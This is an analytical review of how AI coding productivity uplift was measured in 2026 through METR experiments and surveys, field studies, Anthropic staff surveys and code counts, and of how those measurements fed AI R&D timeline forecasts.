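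Lifland replied that the 1.6x figure on the website was outdated and should be 1.8x. On Kwa's assumptions, 1.8x means 44% automation. If the curve kept rising at the same rate per year, AI would reach 95% about 2.7 years after the start of 2026, instead of 3.9. The correction moves the date by more than a year, and no available study could have shown which value was closer to the truth. The 20% figure for the previous year was also an assumption.

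Lifland's main objection was that there was "such little evidence about current uplift" and about the trend it followed. It was also unclear whether automation follows a logistic curve, or how the automated share translates into uplift. Lifland doubted that uplift would give much narrower forecasts than time horizons, though it might do as well or slightly better. Lifland also thought the simpler model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that the model's range was narrower than Kwa's own uncertainty, and that there was no hard data on uplift yet.

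They also agreed that, if the data improved, forecasts based directly on uplift might be better than ones based on time horizons by the end of 2026. METR lists three ways to estimate current uplift: running randomized trials, studying transcripts of people using coding agents on real work, and asking employees of AI companies. Kwa hoped to have evidence by the second or third quarter of 2026 that the automation curve was steep.

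## METR's second experiment and its worker survey, February to May 2026

In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the first new measurement of 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. It came from the experiment METR had begun the previous August. AI now seemed to speed developers up slightly, whereas the first trial had found a slowdown. METR did not trust the result and thought the true gain was probably larger, but could not tell by how much.

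### The second experiment

Ten of the 57 participants had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and less mature ones. The procedure was the same as in the first trial, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in completion time | Task speedup | Interval for the speedup |
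|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

Both new intervals include 1x, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect. The returning developers seem to have gained more than the new ones, which is surprising if AI helps most in small, young projects. But the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

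METR published the data, and the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD pooled the two groups and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.06x.

### Why refusals push the estimate down

More developers than before told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

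An example with invented numbers shows how this lowers the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so the full list takes 20 hours without AI and 16 hours with it, a speedup of 1.25x. Suppose the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up. The remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 hours with it, so the measured speedup is 1.08x. Randomization cannot correct for this, because the three withheld tasks never entered the experiment.

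The estimate is also too low if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to join. Some participants failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the recorded times without AI were too short, which again makes AI look less useful.

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour for tedious work probably made refusals more common, but METR (2026) thought higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Because pay fell while the tools were improving, the rise in refusals is a poor measure of how much more useful AI had become.

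This reasoning assumes that AI helps most on the tasks where developers expect it to. The first trial gave some support for that, and so does TFD's reanalysis. Tasks took 12% less time with AI when developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and 5% less time otherwise. TFD picked the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, so the true difference may be smaller.

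TFD also made a rough adjustment, assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favorable cases in the data. Under these assumptions, AI reduced task time by 20%, a speedup of 1.25x. TFD did not offer this as a correction, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. If many of them were like the 20-hour issue that takes 2 hours with AI, the adjustment is far too small.

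Task times were also hard to measure, because developers often turn to something else while an AI agent runs. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slow, and counting only the time spent prompting and checking can make it look very fast. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, which a comparison of completion times leaves out.

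### How the estimate became a floor

Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the experiment in a forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They summarized its result as 1.04x to 1.2x, the central estimates for the two groups of developers. Because METR believed that refusals had biased both estimates downward, Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as "something like a lower bound" on coding uplift.

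The bias makes a higher value more likely, but 1.04x isn't a statistical lower bound, because the intervals for both groups extend down to 0.92x. METR's argument was also about open-source developers working on their own projects. Applying it to engineers at AI companies requires assuming that they gain at least as much, which is plausible given their access to the newest tools, but the experiment did not test this.

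Even as a lower bound, the result is of little use to a forecaster. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, speedups of 1.04x and 1.22x correspond to AI R&D progress multipliers of about 1.01x and 1.05x. But in a forecast that doubles the excess over 1x every five months, starting from 1.04x instead of 1.2x delays the milestone by nearly a year. The experiment's clearest contribution was to weaken the case for a current speedup below 1x.

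METR listed several possible replacements for the design, including shorter experiments with higher pay and experiments in which everyone does the same task. It tried the second idea later in the year, in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to make an AI model's training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

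Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason to refuse. However, the 1.8x figure compares a new model with an older one. To estimate the speedup over no AI, a forecaster would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helped on the same task. A series of such comparisons could still show how quickly uplift is growing, which Kwa had argued was more useful for a forecast than one precise value.

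### Asking workers about value instead of speed

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked them separately about speed (how long their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become).

The two can differ widely. Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, and the site would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI contributes nothing to the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without it, a speedup of 3.9x. But if the website hardly matters to the person's project, AI has barely raised the value of the week's work. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick.

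The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for METR's three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR considered value much closer than speed to an employee's contribution to AI research, so a forecaster estimating labor uplift should start from the value figures. With experiment compute fixed, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 converts a serial uplift of 3x into a multiplier of 1.83x, but uplifts of 1.4x to 2x into multipliers of only 1.20x to 1.46x.

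However, it is doubtful that the answers describe serial uplift. In one value question, METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, which is close to the definition of serial uplift. In another, it asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, which is close to parallel uplift. Under the square-root rule, a person who answers "two months" should need about four copies. METR expected larger answers to the question about copies, but did not clearly find them. Respondents may not have considered the effort of coordinating extra people. If an answer of 2x means parallel uplift, the multiplier falls from 1.46x to about 1.21x.

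METR also asked for the value of AI at other dates. The median respondent recalled 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. On these figures, the excess over 1x doubled about every seven months in the first year, but its doubling time would lengthen to about 20 months in the second. Respondents expected uplift to keep rising, but much more slowly than if the past trend continued.

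The recalled figure calls for caution because it is close to what participants in METR's first trial believed about their own speed in early 2025, when METR measured a slowdown. The survey's respondents were different people doing different work, so their memory may be accurate. But the agreement between the two sets of self-reports is little evidence of that, since the first set was wrong.

METR had further reasons to discount the answers:

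- Its own employees reported lower gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leaned toward the explanation that they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and had adjusted for it, though they might also have overcorrected or had different work.
- Seven respondents gave at least 10x on two of the value questions. METR could check public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It found only one case where AI agents really seemed to be doing an impressive amount, and suspected that even there the gain was in quantity rather than value.
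- The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire.

METR did not turn these doubts into a numerical correction. It noted that surveys generally show larger gains than field experiments, but most of the relevant experiments dated from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better tools may explain some of the gap. METR still thought averages this high were possible. It recommended that AI companies run similar surveys, preferably of managers, and include questions about value. It guessed that employees answering Anthropic's surveys were thinking of speed.

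### The April 2026 forecast update

On April 2, the AI Futures Project published the update mentioned earlier. The results of METR's second experiment had been public for five weeks, and METR was still running its survey. The update moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project did not include the experiment or any other productivity study among its stated reasons.

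Three of its four main reasons concerned METR's time horizons: the new version of the data, the results for newer models, and a faster estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. The fourth reason was Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6, which he found so capable that an 80% time horizon of one year, instead of three, now seemed enough for an Automated Coder.

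These changes could account for the whole revision of about a year and a half. At Kokotajlo's new rate, each doubling arrives 1.5 months sooner, which saves 15 months over ten doublings. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six more months. The actual savings would be smaller than this total of 21 months because the full model also lets the doublings speed up over time.

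The project also cited real-world evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by early February. An earlier review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), had found quantitative measures of progress advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner.

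Coding uplift appeared only in a footnote about minor changes. The forecasters had updated their estimate of current uplift because time had passed since December, and they cited no new measurement. They still wanted a solid trend in coding uplift, which one of them rated well above time horizons in a reply preserved with the AI Futures Project's post. METR's two experiments could not supply such a trend because they used mostly different developers, the second was badly biased, and the first gave a value below 1x.

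Time horizons also changed another forecaster's view. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explained that by early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and the prediction looked much too conservative. That estimate was also imprecise, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This range covers about 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at Kokotajlo's new rate. But the estimate belonged to a series of measurements that went back to 2019, and no such series existed for uplift.

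### Two field studies of output

Two studies published between May and July observed developers in their ordinary work and measured their output. Neither required anyone to give up AI, so they avoided the problem of refusals.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit developers' use of commercial AI tools. By April 2026, the average developer who was still active was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement.

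Much else had changed at the company in that time, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers there in the same months. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46x. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave about 1.14x and 1.18x. The researchers thought these were too low because both methods counted the company-wide rise of early 2026 as a change over time rather than an effect of AI. The same data support values from slightly above 1x to more than 2x, depending on how much of the company-wide trend is attributed to AI.

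The median size of pull requests rose from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra ones were not just the same work split into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The effect was much larger in code repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be due to chance). This fits METR's finding that AI slowed people down in mature projects, and suggests that how much AI raises productivity at an AI company depends on the age of its code.

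Reviewers' load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though that is only a coarse check on quality.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. The gain shrank at each later stage, to 50% for the number of projects a developer worked on and 30% for releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of newly launched apps did not.

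Treating each result as a measure of coding uplift and applying the earlier worked example's conversion gives these multipliers:

| Evidence | Coding uplift | AI R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second experiment, new developers | 1.04x | 1.01x |
| METR's second experiment, returning developers | 1.22x | 1.05x |
| He and colleagues, main estimate | 1.46x | 1.10x |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 1.3x | 1.07x |
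| Demirer and colleagues, commits | 2.8x | 1.24x |

Which row to use depends on what counts as output. A commit may contain very little. A count of releases includes only software for users, but much of the code in an AI company is written for experiments that are never released. The main estimate from He and colleagues happens to match the 1.1x multiplier that Lifland had chosen in December.

Neither study appears to have entered a forecast. Both were available by August 2026, but that month Lifland and colleagues listed only METR's second experiment, an Anthropic staff survey and a private estimate by Greenblatt as evidence for present coding uplift. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named METR's report on Anthropic as their biggest single source. Obscurity is not an obvious explanation, at least for the GitHub study, because Demirer and colleagues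 thanked three METR researchers in it.

Neither study covered a leading AI company or gave a clean trend from one AI model to the next, which limited their use as evidence for these forecasts. When He and colleagues tested for jumps after new models came out, they found as large an effect after an invented release date in August 2025 as after the real ones.

The GitHub study could still have informed another part of the AI Futures Model. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This elasticity measures how well extra input of one kind can make up for a shortage of another, with zero meaning not at all. The exponents of −2 in the model's coding formula imply an elasticity of about 0.33. If 0.25 also applied between coding tasks, the exponent in the simplified formula for coding uplift would fall from 1.5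 to 1.33, giving 1 / (1 − share automated)^1.33. At 79% automation, the halfway point in the earlier example, parallel coding uplift would be about 8x instead of 10x.

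## What Anthropic reported about its own staff, 2025 to July 2026

Forecasters most need to know how fast researchers and engineers at leading AI companies work, but few productivity studies cover them. Anthropic began to fill this gap in late 2025 by surveying small groups of its staff about several new models. In mid-2026, it also reported how much code its staff were producing.

The survey results rose from a median of 1.25x in September 2025 to an average of about 4x in April 2026. If the 4x figure described labor uplift, AI was already helping far more than most forecasters had assumed. Greenblatt did not believe the uplift was that large, but said that if he did, his expected wait for an Automated Coder would fall from four years to 1.3 years.

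### The staff surveys

When Anthropic releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. The staff surveys asked about productivity, but Anthropic ran them mainly to find out whether a model could replace a junior researcher, because its safety policy calls for stronger precautions once a model can.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, seven members of the technical staff each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks. Six estimated how much it raised their productivity: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, or 1.25x. The person who reported about 100% was now spending most of the working day managing several AI agents. Four of the seven thought most of their gain came from Claude Code rather than from the new model's improvement over the previous one.

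In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.5 with 18 people, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. The median answer was 2x and the mean was 3.2x, so a few people must have given very high answers. The rise from 1.25x two months earlier is hard to interpret because the group was different and the earlier group was tiny.

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6 and deliberately included staff in infrastructure and maintenance roles. The respondents' estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.5x and a median of 2x. Anthropic called these results more modest than those of earlier surveys, which had focused on heavy users. The mean was lower than in November, but the median was the same.

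In its April survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked technical staff to compare their productivity with what it would be without AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean gives very high answers less weight than an ordinary mean does, and is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers. The geometric mean in the Opus 4.6 survey was therefore at most 2.5x. If the two groups were comparable, reported uplift rose to at least 1.6 times its earlier level in two months.

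It is unclear whether they were, because Anthropic did not state in that system card how many people answered or how it chose them. The same document included a separate survey of 18 people about replacing entry-level staff. Anthropic gave more details in the later system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model and date | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7, of whom 6 gave a number | median 1.25x |
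| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly the heaviest users | median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | number not in the system card | geometric mean about 4x |

Anthropic also changed how it used the answers. For both 2025 surveys, it set a median answer below 3x as one of two conditions for concluding that a model could not yet automate a junior researcher's job. In February it had no fixed threshold, and in April the average passed 3x.

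The four results do not form a clean trend because the sample and the reported statistic changed over time. In August, the AI Futures Project still used Anthropic's staff surveys as evidence of growth when it built a forecast on coding uplift.

### METR's criticism of the February risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic also argued, in a risk report, that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

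METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one person's missing answer as a no, which matters in a survey this small. METR objected, too, that the argument considered only full automation and missed the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers. Forecasters use uplift to track that possibility.

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It recommended that Anthropic use larger samples, different framing and finer answer options, and collect other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

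The Opus 4.6 survey shows how unstable such answers can be. Anthropic asked the 16 participants whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given up to three months of work on the software around it. Five said that it probably could or already did. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. It did not describe a similar check on the 11 who had said no, or on anyone's productivity estimate. If five of the 16 could misjudge this question, some participants may also have meant quite different things by "productivity".

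### How much uplift would double progress

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that an average gain of 4x did not meet it. It argued that gains on individual tasks do not produce equal gains in research, partly because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x.

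Greenblatt found this very hard to believe if "uplift" meant serial labor uplift. In the April essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt applied the formula from the earlier worked example, with experiment compute held fixed and software responsible for two thirds of overall progress:

AI R&D progress multiplier = 4^0.55 = about 2.15x

overall progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 = about 1.75x

On these assumptions, doubling overall progress needs a multiplier of 2.5x, and therefore a labor uplift of about 5.3x, so a true 4x uplift would already be close to the threshold. Under the formula, a 40x uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast, although Greenblatt trusted the formula only for increases below about 30x. Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Model to imply that doubling overall progress would require an uplift of around 8x.

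The 3.5x figure that also appears in this discussion comes from the same formula as the 5.3x and is not a revision of it. A labor uplift of 3.5x brings the AI R&D progress multiplier to 2x, while doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3x.

Much of the gap between 5x and 40x could come from two uncertain inputs, the exponent on labor and the share of progress that comes from software. The labor uplift needed to double overall progress varies widely across Greenblatt's range of exponents, and between Greenblatt's software share and the one in AI 2027:

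| Exponent on labor | Software is two thirds of progress | Software is half of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.55 | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.3 | 21x | 39x |

The most pessimistic combination almost exactly reproduces Anthropic's figure of 40x. A requirement that high is not absurd, but it takes an exponent at the bottom of Greenblatt's range and a larger role for training compute than Greenblatt assumed. The match does not show how Anthropic reached its figure, because the company did not publish its estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output.

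Another possibility is that the 4x was not a serial labor uplift. Anthropic followed it with a remark about gains "on individual tasks", which suggests staff were thinking of particular tasks that AI had sped up. The table uses Greenblatt's exponent and software share to convert several interpretations of the same answer.

| What 4x might describe | Serial labor uplift | AI R&D progress multiplier | Overall progress |
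|---|---|---|---|
| All work, done faster by the same people | 4x | 2.15x | 1.75x |
| The equivalent of four times the staff (square-root rule) | 2x | 1.46x | 1.31x |
| Coding only, at half of working time | 1.6x | 1.29x | 1.20x |

If the answers described parallel uplift, doubling overall progress would require a parallel uplift of about 28x, which is seven times what staff reported and not far from Anthropic's "order of magnitude". Greenblatt also suggested an even simpler reading, that the survey might mostly record impressions that match no defined quantity. Anthropic could then be predicting only that progress will have doubled by the time staff report 40x in such a survey. Greenblatt would have accepted that, but wanted the company to say so.

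### Anthropic's other reasons

Anthropic had another reason to address the threshold in April, which was that its models had been improving faster. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one score and found that the score had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the starting point chosen for the recent period. These rates were based on only a few models, and the score for Mythos Preview was especially uncertain because most of the available tests were too easy for it.

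Anthropic attributed the faster improvement to its human researchers. It had interviewed the people behind the advances, and they had received little help from the AI of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. It had also looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

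The company also argued that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from older models, so it would not count toward the new model's effect. Greenblatt thought this was backward, because if older, weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

### Why a true 4x would have mattered so much

Greenblatt's median forecast in April 2026 was that the Automated Coder was four years away. If the labor uplift at Anthropic were really 4x, that median would have fallen to about 1.3 years. His median for AI R&D parity, roughly the point where AI matches the human staff across AI research as a whole, would have fallen from five years to 2.5.

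Little of this change would have come from expecting faster progress, because the observed pace already includes AI's help, as one reader of the essay objected. Greenblatt answered that high uplift would mean AI was much further along than it seemed. An AI that makes every employee four times as productive must already do most of the staff's work, and would have less left to learn before it could do the rest. Greenblatt was using uplift to measure how close AI is to a milestone, as the AI Futures Project also did in August.

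Greenblatt doubted the 4x figure mainly because Anthropic employees who were reasonably well informed and had considered the question in some detail seemed to put serial labor uplift closer to 1.5x. Greenblatt's own guess was 1.55x with Mythos Preview, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. Redwood Research's discussion of the essay adds an estimate of 1.3x for Opus 4.5. By the formula above, 1.55x gives a multiplier of 1.27x and makes overall progress 1.18 times as fast. Greenblatt described the guess as low-confidence and imprecise, and outsiders could not check the conversations behind it.

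Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also given a much lower figure than the surveys. In a February podcast interview quoted by a reader of the essay, he put the "total factor" speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If this meant the AI R&D progress multiplier, the formula implies a labor uplift of 1.3x to 1.4x. The median answer in that month's Opus 4.6 survey was 2x.

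Readers suggested reasons why employees' answers could be too high even if everyone was honest. Someone who has just received a much better model tends to think of the tasks that used to take the most time and now take very little, and is slower to notice the tasks that have not sped up and now fill the week. An average over employees is also a poor measure of how much a company speeds up if its work has to pass through a bottleneck. If most people work four times as fast but one essential step does not speed up as much, finished work waits at that step. But another reader argued that a company can move people and money to the slow step or find a way around it.

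METR's (2026) survey of technical workers suggests roughly how large the correction might be. Respondents reported a median gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. If the same relationship held at Anthropic on a logarithmic scale, a 4x gain in speed would correspond to a 1.5x to 2.4x gain in value. Greenblatt's guess is at the bottom of this range. Because METR's figures are also self-reported, they can be used to correct for confusion between speed and value, but not for general optimism.

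Greenblatt thought a good survey was among the best available ways to estimate uplift, especially for a model that outsiders could not use. Such a survey would define its terms exactly and ask employees who understood the definitions and were interested in forecasting, even if they were not a representative sample. Greenblatt also wanted Anthropic's leaders to publish their own estimates in the same terms. METR's advice instead stressed larger samples, which reduce random error but would not help when respondents understand a question in different ways.

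### Eight times as much code

Anthropic next published a measure based on merged code rather than self-reported productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

In July, Kwa tried to work out what this implied for labor uplift. It was a personal analysis, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with it. The simplest version treats research as a product of code and everything else, with equal weights because researchers spent about half their time on code before AI:

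research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by 8^0.5, a serial labor uplift of about 2.83x. Greenblatt's exponent then gives

AI R&D progress multiplier = 2.83^0.55 = about 1.77x

With software responsible for two thirds of progress, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

The result differs from the earlier worked example, where an eightfold coding speedup would give a labor uplift of only 1.78x. That example assumed that people did the same work as before, but Anthropic's staff wrote far more code. If they still spend half their time coding, their new output would have taken them 4.5 times as long without AI. The true gain is between 1.78x, if the extra code has no value beyond the time saved, and 4.5x, if all of it is worth as much as the old code. Kwa's formula gives a value between the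 two because it assumes that each extra line is worth less than the one before.

Kwa thought an uplift of this size was consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress, since a labor uplift of 2.83x would make research only 1.77 times as fast. Kwa did not find this reassuring. Doubling the speed of research through labor alone would take an uplift of 3.5x, which Kwa thought would require AI to automate more than 90% of coding. But the compute available for research was tripling every year, and under Greenblatt's formula that alone speeds up research by about 1.6x a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labor uplift reached 3.5x, research would be 5.1 times as fast, yet the company's threshold would not have been triggered until labor uplift reached 3.5x.

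### Why substitutability hardly matters

The formula above assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between code and other work. Nobody knows the true value for AI research.

This uncertainty would normally be a serious problem. To see why it matters little here, let g be how much faster staff write code per hour, U the labor uplift and M the increase in code output. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then for any σ other than 1

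U = (0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic reported M = 8, so each choice of σ leaves only one possible coding speedup and one possible labor uplift.

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent on code | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
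| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding as AI speeds it up, so they can produce eight times as much code only if the speedup per hour is extremely large. The time they save goes into other work, which raises their output. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the same eightfold increase. The speedup is therefore larger when the extra code is less valuable, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

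They cancel this neatly only because of a coincidence. Kwa shows that, for σ near 1, the effect on the estimate is proportional to

−ln(M) + (ln(M))² / 2

which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. At M = 8 it is still close to zero. If code output had risen 20-fold, the same equations would give a labor uplift anywhere from 3.4x to 6.0x for values of σ between 0.5 and 2. Forecasters who apply the square-root shortcut to later code counts will therefore have to worry about substitutability again.

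The code count also limits how low the elasticity can be. At σ = 0, where extra code is useless without more of the other work, researchers would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code, however fast AI became. Kwa thought it reasonable to assume that coding was less than 23 times as fast and that staff still spent more than 17% of their time on it, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, but for ordinary software rather than research. If the elasticity were that low at Anthropic, the most likely explanation for an eightfold increase in code would be that staff were writing a lot of code that was not worth the time.

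Kwa also dropped the assumption that AI speeds up all coding equally, and instead assumed that it speeds up important code much less than low-stakes code. If each made up half of coding time before AI, an eightfold increase in output would mean that low-stakes code was being written about 23 times as fast and important code only 2.8 times as fast. Labor uplift would then be 2.49x. Raising the share of low-stakes code from 30% to 90% lowers the uplift from 2.66x to 2.33x.

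### What could make the estimate too high

All these versions assume that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line written by hand in earlier years, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. The only experimental evidence Kwa cites comes from METR's early-2025 trial. Ten of its developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. That estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 1.22x to 2.57x, and it was measured with much older models. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, real output has risen 4.4-fold instead of eightfold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives a labor uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

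Wordy AI code distorts estimates of output growth less than estimates of the level of output. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and Kwa had heard nothing to suggest that the newest models were much wordier. If wordiness stayed the same, it cancels out of the comparison between quarters, and real output rose 3.2-fold in half a year. In that case, labor uplift rose 1.8-fold over the same period by the square-root rule. Kwa cautioned that as coding gets faster, people may stop reading the code and not notice it growing longer.

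Some of the new code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa gives the example of a colleague redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. The models already include a decline in the value of extra code, but the actual decline could be steeper. If people choose sensibly, that value has a lower limit. Someone who spends an hour on code that AI makes 25 times faster to write, instead of writing important code by hand, must expect the hour's output to be worth at least as much. Each piece of the AI-written code is then worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as a comparable piece of important code. This limit is so low that most of the increase could still have little value.

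The equations also assume that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, but they may write more code because it is convenient or has become fun, or because the company encourages it. The developers in METR's first trial kept using AI while it slowed them down. Kwa attributed part of that to inexperience, which would not apply at Anthropic, but expected poorly spent time to become a bigger problem as coding gets faster.

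Kwa considered two further problems less likely. AI might have made a small amount of trivial code much faster to write and barely helped with the rest, but this is hard to reconcile with how little code people now write by hand. The number of people counted as contributors might also have changed. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so output per person would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding and fall if many non-engineers started.

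There are also reasons to think 2.83x is too low. That estimate leaves out any productivity gain from AI in the non-coding half of the job. If AI makes that half even 1.3 times as productive, labor uplift rises to about 3.2x. Anthropic's figure also covers only about the first half of the quarter, and if the trend continued, output would be more than ten times the old level by the end of June.

Kwa's central estimate was a labor uplift of about 2.5x, which makes research 1.66 times as fast under Greenblatt's exponent. Kwa thought an uplift below 2x was unlikely, because it would take a large effect from at least one of the three main problems. But moderate effects can add up. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as wordy and half of what remains is worthless, useful output has risen only 2.2-fold. Labor uplift is then about 1.5x and research is about 1.24 times as fast, close to Greenblatt's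 April guess. Anthropic could narrow the range with data it already holds, by comparing samples of old and new code and measuring what share of their time its researchers now spend coding.

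## Forecasting from the growth of coding uplift, August 2026

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to forecast the Automated Coder mainly from coding uplift. The forecast date now depended heavily on the present speedup, which had been a minor input to the project's earlier models. The simplest form of the method needs only three numbers, and Kokotajlo's estimates of them give a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

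### Why the project preferred uplift

The December model used the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The AI Futures Project saw two large weaknesses in this approach. It was unclear how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, a problem Kwa had raised for METR in February.

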